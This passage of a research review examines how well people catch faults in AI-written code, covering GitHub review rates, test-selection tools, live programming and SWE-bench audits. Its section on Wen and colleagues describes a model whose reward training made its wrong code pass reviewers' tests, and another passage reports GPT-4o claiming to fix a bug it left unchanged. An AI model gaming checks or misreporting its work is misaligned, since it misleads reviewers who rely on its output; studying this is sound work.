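GitHub's public records cover far more reviews than any experiment, and the reviewers weren't taking part in a study. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had comments only from AI agents, so 84% showed no sign of human involvement in the review.

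That figure may not contradict the survey, because human-written changes often had no visible human review either. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. In projects without a human-written comparison, the share for agents' pull requests works out at about 10%. Visible human review therefore seems to depend heavily on the project, so the overall figure of 84% is weak evidence of how reviewers respond to AI authorship.

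Authorship made more difference to the kind of review. Among reviewed pull requests, people did the whole review without AI agents for 25% of those written by humans and 8% of those written by agents. Instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failing check, made up 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones.

A pull request without comments may still have been reviewed carefully. A maintainer can read a change and approve it without writing anything. The person who asked an agent for the code may have checked it before opening the pull request, or colleagues may have discussed it in a meeting. Duma and colleagues counted all such cases as unreviewed because they couldn't tell from the records whether a silent review had taken place. Their total also isn't limited to merged changes, so it may include some that projects never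 used.

A comment also doesn't prove that somebody checked the code. The researchers' category for human review includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They tried to separate these from substantive criticism but couldn't do so reliably.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked only at merged pull requests and found much more human review. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones.

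The two sets of figures differ just as widely for human-written code, so AI authorship can't explain most of the difference. Duma and colleagues found no visible human review for 69% of human-written pull requests, compared with about 14% in Agarwal and colleagues' data. Much of the gap must come from how the researchers chose projects and defined a review.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, agents' pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who asked for the code counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. The developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the author was the only person who examined it in 21.5% of human-written ones. Both definitions are defensible, since the developer didn't write the code but did decide what it should do and may want to see it merged.

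The trend over time is also uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that more of the agents' merged changes received human review, but they cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as time went on. These findings could both be right if more projects have begun to review agents' work while individual reviewers have become more relaxed about it.

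### Why the answers and the behaviour differ

The survey and the experiments probably disagree partly because they covered different things. The survey was about AI-written pull requests in general, which often come with problems such as unfamiliar contributors and missing context. The experiments removed those problems and changed little except the label. A reviewer could truthfully report being stricter with typical AI-written changes and still treat two identical pieces of code alike, whatever their labels. On this account, reviewers are stricter because of the circumstances in which AI code arrives, and the label alone would add little.

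The survey's question about blocking also covered only cases where the reviewer still had a doubt. Reviewers often feel sure of wrong verdicts, so even a reviewer who blocks every AI-written change they doubt will approve a faulty change that raises no doubt. In the letter-pair function, a reviewer who thought the comment settled the rule about ties would have no reason left to block the change.

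That can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues' participants accepted more incorrect revisions in complex code, which should have given them more reason for doubt. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who are overloaded or unsure may accept whatever suggestion they are given. If so, reviewers may be least likely to follow their own strict rules when the code is complex and they need those rules most.

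Project records also reflect limited time and divided responsibility. A reviewer may intend to check every critical case but have a dozen other pull requests waiting. The developer who requested the code may expect a colleague to check it, while the colleague assumes the developer already has. None of these studies measured whether this happens, but it would lead reviewers to give strict answers in a survey and thin reviews on GitHub.

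An experiment could separate these explanations by giving reviewers realistic pull requests with known faults and independently varying whether an AI wrote the code, whether a named person vouches for it, and how much time the reviewer has. It would need to record both the faulty changes that reviewers approve and the correct ones they block.

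## Do tests protect reviewers better than reading does?

Running code shows reviewers what it does, which they can only infer from reading the code or an explanation of what it is meant to do. In the few experiments on whether running code helps, reviewers tended to judge code more accurately when a tool chose revealing tests for them or displayed the program's values as it ran. But the experiments were small, and some reviewers accepted wrong code even after running it.

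### What a test result is worth

An explanation can contain the same mistake as the code, but the result of running the code depends only on the code. When the letter-pair function returns "ca" for "agagcaca", a reviewer who knows the answer should be "ag" has proof of a bug, regardless of the comment above the code. Checking one answer is also easier than checking a whole function.

A passed test is weaker evidence, and its value depends on the input. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong, and every correct program passes a test. If half of the wrong programs fail it, 90 programs pass and 10 of those are wrong, so the share of wrong programs is 11% among those that pass, down from 20%. If all the wrong programs pass, as the letter-pair function does on "abab", the share stays at 20% and the reviewer has learned nothing from the test. A reviewer who doesn't know where the fault is has to guess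 which input would reveal it.

### How TiCoder chooses a test

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduces TiCoder, a tool that chooses the input for the reviewer. The user describes a function, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, then shows the user one test and asks whether it matches what they want. It removes the programs that fail the test if the user says yes, or the programs that pass if the user says no. It can then ask about another test, and it finishes by showing the remaining programs and the tests the user approved.

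The best test to ask about is one on which the programs disagree. TiCoder gives each test the score

min(P, F) / max(P, F),

where P is the number of programs that pass the test and F is the number that fail it. The score is 1 when the programs split evenly and 0 when they all pass or all fail.

In the paper's main example, the user wants a function that returns true only if a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by one underscore. Of programs A, B and C, only C is correct. The table follows that example's pattern of passes and failures.

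| Proposed test | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello_world" gives true | pass | fail | fail | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb_cc" gives true | pass | pass | fail | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" gives true | pass | pass | pass | 0 |

The model got the first two tests wrong, because both strings should give false, but they are still the most useful ones to ask about. If the user rejects the first test, TiCoder removes A. The second test then splits B and C evenly, so its score rises to 1, and if the user rejects it too, only C is left. If TiCoder had started with the second test, a single rejection would have removed both wrong programs.

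The score determines the minimum share of programs that an answer will remove. With a score of s, the smaller group contains s/(1 + s) of the programs, so either answer removes at least a third of them when the score is 1/2 and at least half when it is 1.

The example also shows why the user's answers matter. TiCoder ranks programs by how many of the tests they pass, so before the user answers, A comes first because it passes all three. The model's mistaken tests match its mistaken program, and only somebody who knows what the function is for can tell that both are wrong.

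TiCoder's scoring does not prioritize tests for a mistake that all the programs share. The programs all pass or all fail any such test, so it scores 0.

### The study of 15 programmers

To find out whether this helps people, Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each did three short Python tasks. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written four wrong programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had 15 minutes to say which, if any, of the programs they saw was right.

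One version of the assistant showed participants all five programs and no tests. In the second version, participants first approved or rejected two proposed tests. The third version showed only the inputs of the two tests, and participants had to supply the outputs. The second and third versions removed the programs that were inconsistent with the participant's answers.

| | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply outputs |
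|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Confidence (out of 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Mental workload (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Approving or rejecting tests more than doubled the share of correct judgements (p = 0.001). The gain from supplying outputs wasn't statistically significant. Participants reported a significantly lower workload with both kinds of test. The differences in time and confidence could easily be due to chance. People who supplied outputs were as confident as those who approved or rejected tests, although they were right less often.

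The result for approving tests is strong for such a small study, but probably a little weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers planned for participants to use each version equally often, but the published averages are consistent with 15, 13 and 17 attempts. That would mean 6 of 15, 11 of 13 and 11 of 17 judgements were correct. Fisher's exact test on the first two gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the test doesn't account for the same people appearing in both groups.

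Participants could run the programs in their own editor whichever version they used, so the study didn't compare testing with reading. Some of those without proposed tests ran programs and still chose wrong ones. On the underscore task, two wrote their own tests but found none that exposed the bug, and a third ran nothing. On another task, two tested only some of the programs, guided by a first guess about which was right. So the study mainly found that people did better with tests chosen for them than with whatever checks they thought of themselves.

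Part of the gain also came from having fewer programs to judge. Participants who answered the tests correctly had only three or four programs left, one of them correct. Picking one at random would succeed 25% to 33% of the time, compared with 20% with five programs. That increase is much smaller than the observed difference, but participants also could no longer mistake the wrong programs TiCoder had removed for the correct one. The study can't show how much of the benefit came from removing programs and how much from having an example to reason about.

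The researchers also made sure the tests would be useful by choosing tasks for which the model could write reasonable tests and checking that each test caught one or two programs. A model's tests for a larger piece of software may not be as good, or may be too complicated for a user to judge.

No larger study of TiCoder with real users seems to have followed. Lahiri, who helped develop it, still relied on this one in 2026 and described all 15 participants as professional developers, although most were in academia.

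The control group's unsystematic checks may be typical. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts in which researchers described a single task they had done with AI. They mentioned running the code in 53% of the accounts and reading it in 19%. Only 3% of the accounts mentioned a set of unit tests, and another 3% mentioned asking the AI to explain the code. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the kind of check they described.

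### Why supplying the output is harder

One task in the TiCoder study was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the expected output approved it. Half of the people who had to supply the output themselves said 3, the first gap inside the list. They had overlooked the instruction to start from 0, and a proposed answer of 0 would have reminded them of it.

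A proposed answer could also mislead. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might have approved the test if it had given 3 as the output. But on the underscore task, where both proposed tests had wrong outputs, everyone asked to approve or reject them rejected both.

Supplying an output gives the tool more information than a yes or no, so it would work better if people never made mistakes. The researchers simulated such people by using a correct program to answer the questions for two sets of programming problems. On one set, GPT-4-turbo's first program was correct 69.8% of the time. After one simulated answer, TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct 80.7% of the time if the answer was a yes or no, and 83.9% if it was an output. Real participants did better with yes-or-no questions, apparently because they made more mistakes when they had to work out the output themselves.

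A later experiment found a similar difference with another kind of question. For *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for situations in which candidate programs behave differently and describes the possible behaviours in plain language. For a program that reorganises a table, the question might be whether the result should have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Eighteen computer science students answered such questions for some tasks and gave the correct output for specific inputs in others.

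The students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of the questions about outputs, and took about as long on both. The gap was smallest for tables (93.8% against 86.7%) and widest for image searches (92.3% against 57.8%), where students had to examine photographs and often overlooked or misidentified an object. Guessing explains some of the difference, since a person picking at random from four options will be right a quarter of the time. But guessing can't explain why the gap varied so much between tasks, and the mistakes with photographs suggest that people are more likely to slip when they produce an answer than when they choose one.

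The multiple-choice questions also cover many inputs at once. A user who chooses "one row per user" decides what should happen to every table with repeated users, whereas approving a test covers only one table.

### What a wrong answer does

If a TiCoder user answers a test incorrectly, the tool removes every correct program. The user can then succeed only by saying that none of the remaining programs is right. Such mistakes seem to explain most of the failures among people who supplied outputs. The paper's description of individual errors fits six failures in 17 attempts. Four of these failures began with a wrong output. In the other two, the participant answered the tests correctly and then chose the wrong program.

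The damage could last beyond the session, because TiCoder keeps approved tests to check future changes. A test with the wrong expected output would fail when a later programmer fixed the code. Fakhoury and colleagues say users need a way to skip a test they are unsure about. TiCoder does let users answer that an input is outside what the function is meant to handle, such as a negative number for a square root, in which case it removes nothing.

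Another remedy is to treat each answer as evidence that could be wrong. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) does this for database queries. The tool starts by giving each candidate query a probability based on how often a language model produced it. After a person chooses an output, the tool multiplies each query's probability by the chance of that choice if the query were right, then rescales the probabilities to total 100%.

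In an invented case with two queries, the tool gives the wrong one a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, and people choose the correct output 80% of the time. A correct answer would raise the right query's probability to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. A mistaken answer would lower it to 14%, but two correct answers after that would bring it back to 73%. In TiCoder, the mistaken answer would have permanently eliminated the right query.

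The researchers tested the tool with 11 students who had no experience with the query language SQL and weren't studying computer science. For each of 240 requests, the tool built a tiny database on which the candidate queries gave different results. The students chose the result they thought was correct, without having to read the queries.

One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then kept the names on both lists. Even experts find the fault hard to see in the query. It is easy to see in the result from a database where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, because the query returns "Alice" although neither Alice has both.

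The students chose the right output 72% of the time. After the tool combined their answers, the query it selected was correct for 75% of the requests, compared with 59% for the language model's first choice (p < 0.001). Database experts' queries for the same requests were also correct 75% of the time. Some of the experts' errors involved ties, as in the letter-pair function. For "Who is the youngest person?", one expert's query returned only one name even when several people shared the lowest age.

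The comparison with experts is less reliable than the improvement over the model. Two of the researchers used their own tool to set the ground truth, and changed the experts' answer for 61 of the 240 requests. This may have favoured the distinctions the tool was good at finding. On the hardest group of requests, the tool's preferred query was correct only 47% of the time.

Even so, the result is more encouraging than what Virk and Liu found when they gave non-programmers accurate written explanations of data analyses, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. A student choosing between two outputs only had to understand the request, while Virk and Liu's participants had to notice what was wrong with a method, often without knowing what a better one would have produced.

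*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses a similar calculation to decide which input to ask about next. On the CodeARC benchmark, the method raised the accuracy of most of the models tested, by up to 22 percentage points, while needing up to 10.5 fewer examples. Choosing inputs better would reduce the number of questions a reviewer has to answer, but would not make each question easier to answer correctly.

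### Watching the values change

Tests compare only a program's final output with the expected one, but a reviewer can also watch the values of its variables as it runs. Ferdowsi and colleagues studied this with live programming, in which the editor continuously displays each variable's value beside the code. Eight of their 17 participants had live values. The other nine could click a button to run the code and add print statements to see intermediate values.

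Both groups received the same five suggestions for each of two tasks. In the letter-pair task, all five were wrong. In the other task, participants calculated statistics from a table of dogs and filled in missing values, and two of the five suggestions were correct. The researchers counted a validation as successful if the participant submitted correct code, or ran out of time while fixing a fault they had correctly identified.

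All six failed validations came from the group without live values. On the letter-pair task, three people submitted wrong code without noticing. On the dog task, three people ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right.

On each task, 3 of the 9 people without live values failed, compared with none of the 8 with them, and a gap this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.206). The evidence is slightly stronger when the two tasks are combined. One participant failed both, so five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with them (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.03). But that calculation mixes two kinds of failure, and the researchers hadn't planned it. The paper's claim that live programming can reduce overreliance is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

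A comment can mislead even someone who runs the code, as happened with participant 15, who failed both tasks. For the letter-pair task, this person chose a suggestion that began with a comment about resolving ties alphabetically, and later cited "reading the comments on what it was doing" as a key reason. The code didn't resolve ties alphabetically. Participant 15 ran it on the researchers' input, in which two pairs were tied, but didn't notice the tie or that other suggestions gave different answers.

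Participant 15 ran the code but couldn't tell that its output was wrong, because the most frequent pair in that input was hard to find by eye. Another participant made the same mistake after running one suggestion, and the third person who accepted wrong code hadn't run it.

The live values made the tie much easier to see. Five of the eight people who had them found the fault by noticing that two pairs had the same count. The other three used their own test inputs or read the code. In the group without live values, only one person found the fault by looking at intermediate values, and four found it in other ways.

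On the dog task, participant 15 added a print statement to each suggestion and ran them all, but lost track of the results, saying "I forgot which ones looked decent." People with live values could switch between suggestions and see the results immediately. They spent 14% of their time on this task in the panel that listed the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others (p = 0.02), and reported less mental effort and frustration. This is consistent with what Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, that people check more when checking takes little effort.

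Live values helped less with repairing code. On the letter-pair task, they didn't reduce the workload, and some people who had identified the fault ran out of time trying to fix it. They also suit short programs with small inputs better than large projects, where a reviewer would have far more values to look through.

### Reading the tests first

Pull requests often include tests, and some developers recommend reading the tests first to learn what the change is meant to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) studied this practice with 92 developers, most of whom had professional experience. The developers reviewed changes to a Java game that contained faults, most of them planted by the researchers. Some developers saw the tests first, some saw the main code first, and some saw only the main code. Those who received tests were shown them as code to read.

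| Share of faults found | Tests first | Main code first | Main code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the main code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems in the main code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% | – |

People who read the tests first did not find significantly more or fewer bugs in the main code. They found more bugs in the tests but fewer maintainability problems, such as misleading names, in the main code (p < 0.01 for both). The order seems to have shifted people's attention without helping them find the bugs that matter most to users.

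Reviewers who had tests to read found no more of those bugs than reviewers without tests. A test that someone only reads is similar to an explanation, since it describes what the code should do, but the reviewer must still work out whether the code does it. The experiment predates AI assistants, but there is no obvious reason reading tests would work better on AI-written code.

Reading tests first could still help when an assistant wrote both the code and the tests, because reviewers who start with the tests are more likely to notice that one is wrong. In a survey by Spadini and colleagues, only 18% of 103 developers said they always or almost always started with the tests. Some wanted to decide for themselves what needed testing before seeing what the author had tested. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) found that reviewers dealt with all the tests first in 29% of the GitHub reviews that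 covered both tests and other code and didn't follow alphabetical file order.

### Tests compared with explanations

The evidence that tests work better is indirect, because no experiment seems to have compared explanations with tests on the same wrong programs. TiCoder's proposed tests raised correct judgements from 40% to 84%, while the comments in Kaufman and Murali's experiment brought no significant improvement. However, the two studies used different people, code and questions.

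The highlighting in *XSearch* is more comparable to TiCoder, because participants in both studies looked for one correct program among five. Highlighting raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, less than TiCoder did, but *XSearch*'s participants did much better without help, so they had less room to improve. The highlighting also left all five programs on the screen, while TiCoder removed some of the wrong ones.

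Li and colleagues' experiment on comments came close to a direct comparison in one respect, because everyone could run their code against ten prepared tests. Comments still increased people's use of ChatGPT's code. But all of that code was correct, so the experiment can't show whether test results would have protected people from a misleading comment.

Explanations and tests can also work together, because a test needs an expected answer and an explanation may supply one. *Testora* (2025) describes a tool that generates tests to find inputs on which a project behaves differently before and after a pull request. The tool compares each difference with the pull request's title, description and other text, and reports those that look unintended. A reviewer would see a specific change in behaviour that the description doesn't account for. But because the tool infers the author's intent from this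 text, a description that repeats the model's misunderstanding could make a bug look deliberate.

In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, Kang (2023) built explanations from program runs. A language model received faulty code and a test that exposed the fault. It proposed a possible cause, used a debugger to check it against the running program, and then wrote a repair. Twenty people, six of them professional developers, judged whether repairs were correct, with or without an explanation based on these steps. Those with the explanation were more accurate for five of six real bugs and took about as long as those without. Every explanation was based on running the code, so the benefit may have come from the debugger's results, the text, or both.

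## When do passing tests mislead reviewers?

A test can reveal a bug only if it uses an input on which the code goes wrong. Suppose a bug shows on a fraction f of all possible inputs, and a reviewer tests k inputs chosen independently and at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − f)^k.

| Share of inputs that show the bug | Chance that 3 tests miss it | 10 tests | 34 tests |
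|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 17% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 71% |

The last column uses the average number of tests per problem that Wen and colleagues ran to decide whether a program was correct. Even that many tests would often miss a bug that shows on 1% of inputs.

A reviewer needs roughly 3/f random tests to have a 95% chance of catching a bug that shows on a fraction f of inputs. That is 59 tests for a bug that shows on 5% of inputs and 299 for one that shows on 1%. Few reviewers would write 59 tests by hand, and they would also have to work out the correct answer for each.

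Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a program has no bugs that appear only on rare inputs. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong, each with a bug that shows on 5% of inputs. After three random tests, about 17 of the 20 still pass, and 18% of the passing programs are wrong. After 34 tests, that share falls to about 4%.

### Real tests aren't random

The formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, because people don't choose inputs at random. The letter-pair function, which handles ties wrongly, fails on about three quarters of random five-letter strings. In a string that short, every pair usually occurs once, so they all tie. The word "hello" exposes the bug, since the function returns "lo" instead of "el". Three random strings would all miss the bug less than 2% of the time.

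But a reviewer is more likely to pick something like "abab", where one pair clearly wins and the right answer is easy to see. Adding "ababab" and "xyxyz" makes three tests but checks nothing new. If only half of reviewers think to test a tie, the other half will miss the bug no matter how many tests they write.

Other bugs are far easier to find with a chosen input than with random ones. Some of the file-opening functions in Perry and colleagues' experiment failed on paths such as "/safedir/../private". Random text would almost never produce such a path, but somebody who knows the attack can find the bug with one test. The same experiment included the signing function that passed its author's tests and was still insecure. Reviewers therefore learn little from the number of tests unless they know what the tests cover.

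The formula also assumes that nobody looked at the code while writing the tests, or at the tests while writing the code, but AI assistants often do both.

### Tests written after the code

A reviewer may ask an assistant for a function and then for tests of it. If the assistant misread the request, the tests can contain the same mistake as the code, and so can an explanation. The assistant can also base the tests on what its code does instead of what the reviewer asked for.

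*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. The researchers had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three sets of Python problems, and kept only the programs that gave wrong answers. The same models then wrote tests from the task description, the faulty code, or both. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

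Tests that models wrote from the description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests they wrote in a conversation where the faulty code had already appeared. All five models did worse after the faulty code had appeared, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

Once a model had the code, it made little use of the description. Tests based on both caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone. On one set of problems, tests written from deliberately vague descriptions alone still beat tests written from the full description and the code. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to check and revise their tests, didn't close the gap.

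Tests that missed more faults still looked thorough by the usual measures. Coverage, the share of lines of code that the tests ran, was about 95% to 99% in both situations. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had the code and checked its own tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. A reviewer could easily be reassured by the larger number of tests, all passing.

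The problem is probably the tests' expected answers. Tests written from the description caught more faults, even though their inputs often triggered the faults less frequently. Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that these tests had better assertions, although they didn't check the assertions directly. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a model shown buggy code can treat the faulty behaviour as intended and write a test that requires it.

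The detection rates are low partly because of how the researchers selected the faulty programs. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests and, for each task, kept the fault that was hardest to expose, so an ordinary bug would be easier to catch. The experiment also can't show how much harm a shared misreading of the description does, because the same model wrote the tests in every condition and could have misread the description each time. It measures only the additional harm from seeing the faulty code.

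### A model trained to pass simple tests

The reverse problem arises when the code is fitted to the tests a reviewer is likely to run. Wen and colleagues studied this in 2024 with a small model that is long outdated. Their figures don't show how often current assistants mislead people, but the experiment remains the most direct evidence of what can happen when training rewards code that satisfies weak checks.

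The researchers first watched people evaluate programs. These reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and used simple inputs, avoiding large numbers, for example. Training a model on human verdicts would have required many more of them, so the researchers instead gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests supplied with its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that most of the untrained model's programs already passed.

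The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Deepseek-Coder that they had already trained to imitate correct solutions. They then used reinforcement learning, which made it better at earning the reward. Ten students judged programs the model wrote before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written them. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The programs were attempts at 250 problems, and no student judged the same problem twice.

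| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The false positive rate in the second row is based only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a difference in problem difficulty can't explain the increase.

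Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Nine of the ten reviewers had a higher error rate on those programs. With so few reviewers, the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.049), and a larger replication could find a noticeably smaller effect.

The reviewers gave most of the additional mistaken approvals with 75% confidence instead of 100%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew the problems were difficult and so hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

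### How the wrong programs got through

Before the reward training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. Afterward, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests. Those tests weren't in the model's training, so it had learned something about the kind of test people write, beyond the specific tests it was rewarded for passing.

In one case, a reviewer was certain a program was correct after it passed all four of the reviewer's tests. The program passed only 26.8% of the tests supplied with the problem. Four tests drawn at random from that set would have had about a 0.5% chance of all passing. The reviewer's tests covered only the part of the problem that the program handled correctly.

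The later programs were also harder to read. Wrong ones had fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces that each do one job, and more branches and loops. For one problem, the original model's program was clear enough that reviewers could see it didn't handle a particular condition. They couldn't follow the later version, so they wrote three tests and accepted it when all three passed. The original program was closer to correct, passing 58.1% of the supplied tests compared with 32.6% for the later one.

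Reviewers also lost some quick ways to spot wrong code. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Tickets cost 25 rubles, and each customer pays with a note worth 25, 50 or 100. The original model's program used the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and reviewers noticed this immediately. The later program included such a check and was still wrong, but it passed all five tests that a reviewer tried.

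Students in this experiment saw no argument that the program was correct, so the result is evidence about weak tests and hard-to-read code, not evidence that fluent explanations persuade reviewers. People often cite it together with another part of the study, on questions about long texts, which did include arguments.

The researchers also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only when its program passed every supplied test. More of its programs were correct, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the two-test reward. Reviewers' confidence also matched their accuracy better. This comparison covered only 160 of the 250 problems, but it suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

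### Was the result built in?

The researchers rewarded a model for passing two easy tests, and it learned to write programs that pass easy tests. An obvious objection is that the experiment shows the effect of a badly chosen reward and is only weak evidence about training on human approval.

Wen and colleagues reply that their reward, which was based on two easy tests, was a fair imitation of the reviewers. It had a correlation of 0.59 with a human verdict, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is nearly as high as the correlation between two human verdicts, 0.63, and higher than the correlation between a program's actual correctness and a human verdict, 0.49.

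This is a good answer to the objection that the reward was arbitrary, but it doesn't show that training on real verdicts would have had the same effect. A person can reject a program for being unreadable, whereas the two tests gave the same reward to clear code and tangled code. The experiment doesn't show whether real reviewers would have discouraged the tangled style that later made their job harder, or would have run two tests and approved the code anyway, as the students often did.

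Other criticisms concern the training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training software cut off about a third of the programming problems, so the model didn't see all of their text. It also limited answers to 384 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code. A model trained this way might write dense programs to fit the limit, or add extra branches to cover requirements it couldn't see. Either would make its code harder to review for reasons unrelated to winning approval.

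Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result. They repeated only part of the question-answering experiment, where the cuts were much more severe. With the full texts, a newer model and revised prompts, training made the model more accurate instead of more misleading. They didn't repeat any of the human evaluations, and nobody seems to have rerun the programming experiment without the cuts.

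In a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they used flawed rewards by design because real reviewers have limited time to write tests. They add that they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and that many companies train models with texts cut short. Their reply defends the experiment as a demonstration of what flawed training can do, but it is a weaker defence of the paper's claim to have studied a standard training process.

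How much the result matters today depends on what developers reward their models for. Training against thorough tests is closer to the control run, while rewarding suggestions that users accept, as the makers of the code editor Cursor do, is closer to the main experiment, although the reward there comes from real people. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in products.

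### Wrong code that passes a project's tests

Large software projects have far more tests than a student can write in ten minutes. Researchers use these tests to grade AI systems, which makes it possible to check how much wrong code passes them. SWE-bench, the best-known collection of tasks graded this way, gives a model a reported problem from a real open-source project and runs the project's tests on its solution. People have checked the 500 tasks in a subset called SWE-bench Verified.

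In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested 11,041 solutions from 30 leading systems with stronger tests. All had passed the original tests, but the stronger ones rejected 2,184, or about one in five. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

To build the stronger tests, the researchers first had a model write tests for lines that the change affected but the existing tests never ran. They then asked a model for plausible but wrong solutions that could pass the tests, and wrote more tests to catch those. The second step was necessary because a test can run a faulty line without using an input that exposes the fault.

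One task, from the web framework Django, involved passing a database password to another program. The password had to be text, so the human developer's solution converted it first. Twenty-five AI solutions left out the conversion but still passed, because the project's test used only the password "secret", which is already text. A password stored as a number would have caused an error.

The one-in-five figure depends on what counts as wrong. Someone could argue that Django's developers never promised to accept numeric passwords, in which case the stronger test is too strict. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that merely copied details of the human solution, but they relied on language models to identify them. Earlier audits found lower rates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which 12.75% of 251 solutions were wrong but passed, and another in which 7.8% of passing solutions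 by three systems were wrong. These studies examined different systems and used different methods, so the true rate for current assistants could lie outside that range.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that vague problem descriptions could lead a system to a wrong solution, even in a benchmark known for good descriptions. Tests based on the same vague description may still pass.

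In the extreme case, a change that does nothing can still pass the tests. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes how GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, returned a piece of code unchanged and confidently reported that it had fixed the bug. If a project has no test for a bug, its tests will pass just as before, and a reviewer who looks only at the results and the description will think the bug has been fixed.

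Yu and colleagues trace the weakness to the purpose of the tests. A developer who fixes a bug writes a test to confirm that particular fix and has no reason to anticipate every wrong fix that somebody else might submit. A test that served the project well for years may therefore be unreliable for checking someone else's fix for the same bug.

### Passing tests and being fit to merge

A change can also pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

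METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-generated pull requests that passed the tests. This estimate accounts for maintainers' inconsistency. When they reviewed human-written changes that their projects had merged years earlier, they accepted only 68%, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI systems by that figure. After this adjustment, scores based on maintainers' decisions were 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests.

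Maintainers rejected many of these changes for poor style or for not following the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to detect. In other cases, they said the change broke other code or didn't solve the original problem. Those objections are directly relevant to whether passing tests can mislead a reviewer, but the maintainers could have been mistaken. They worked without the project's usual automated checks, and METR didn't independently verify whether they were right.

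The newest systems in the study were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025, and each had one attempt with no feedback. METR doesn't claim that AI systems are incapable of writing acceptable changes, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. Newer models may do better, but passing tests should still cover only part of what a maintainer has to judge.

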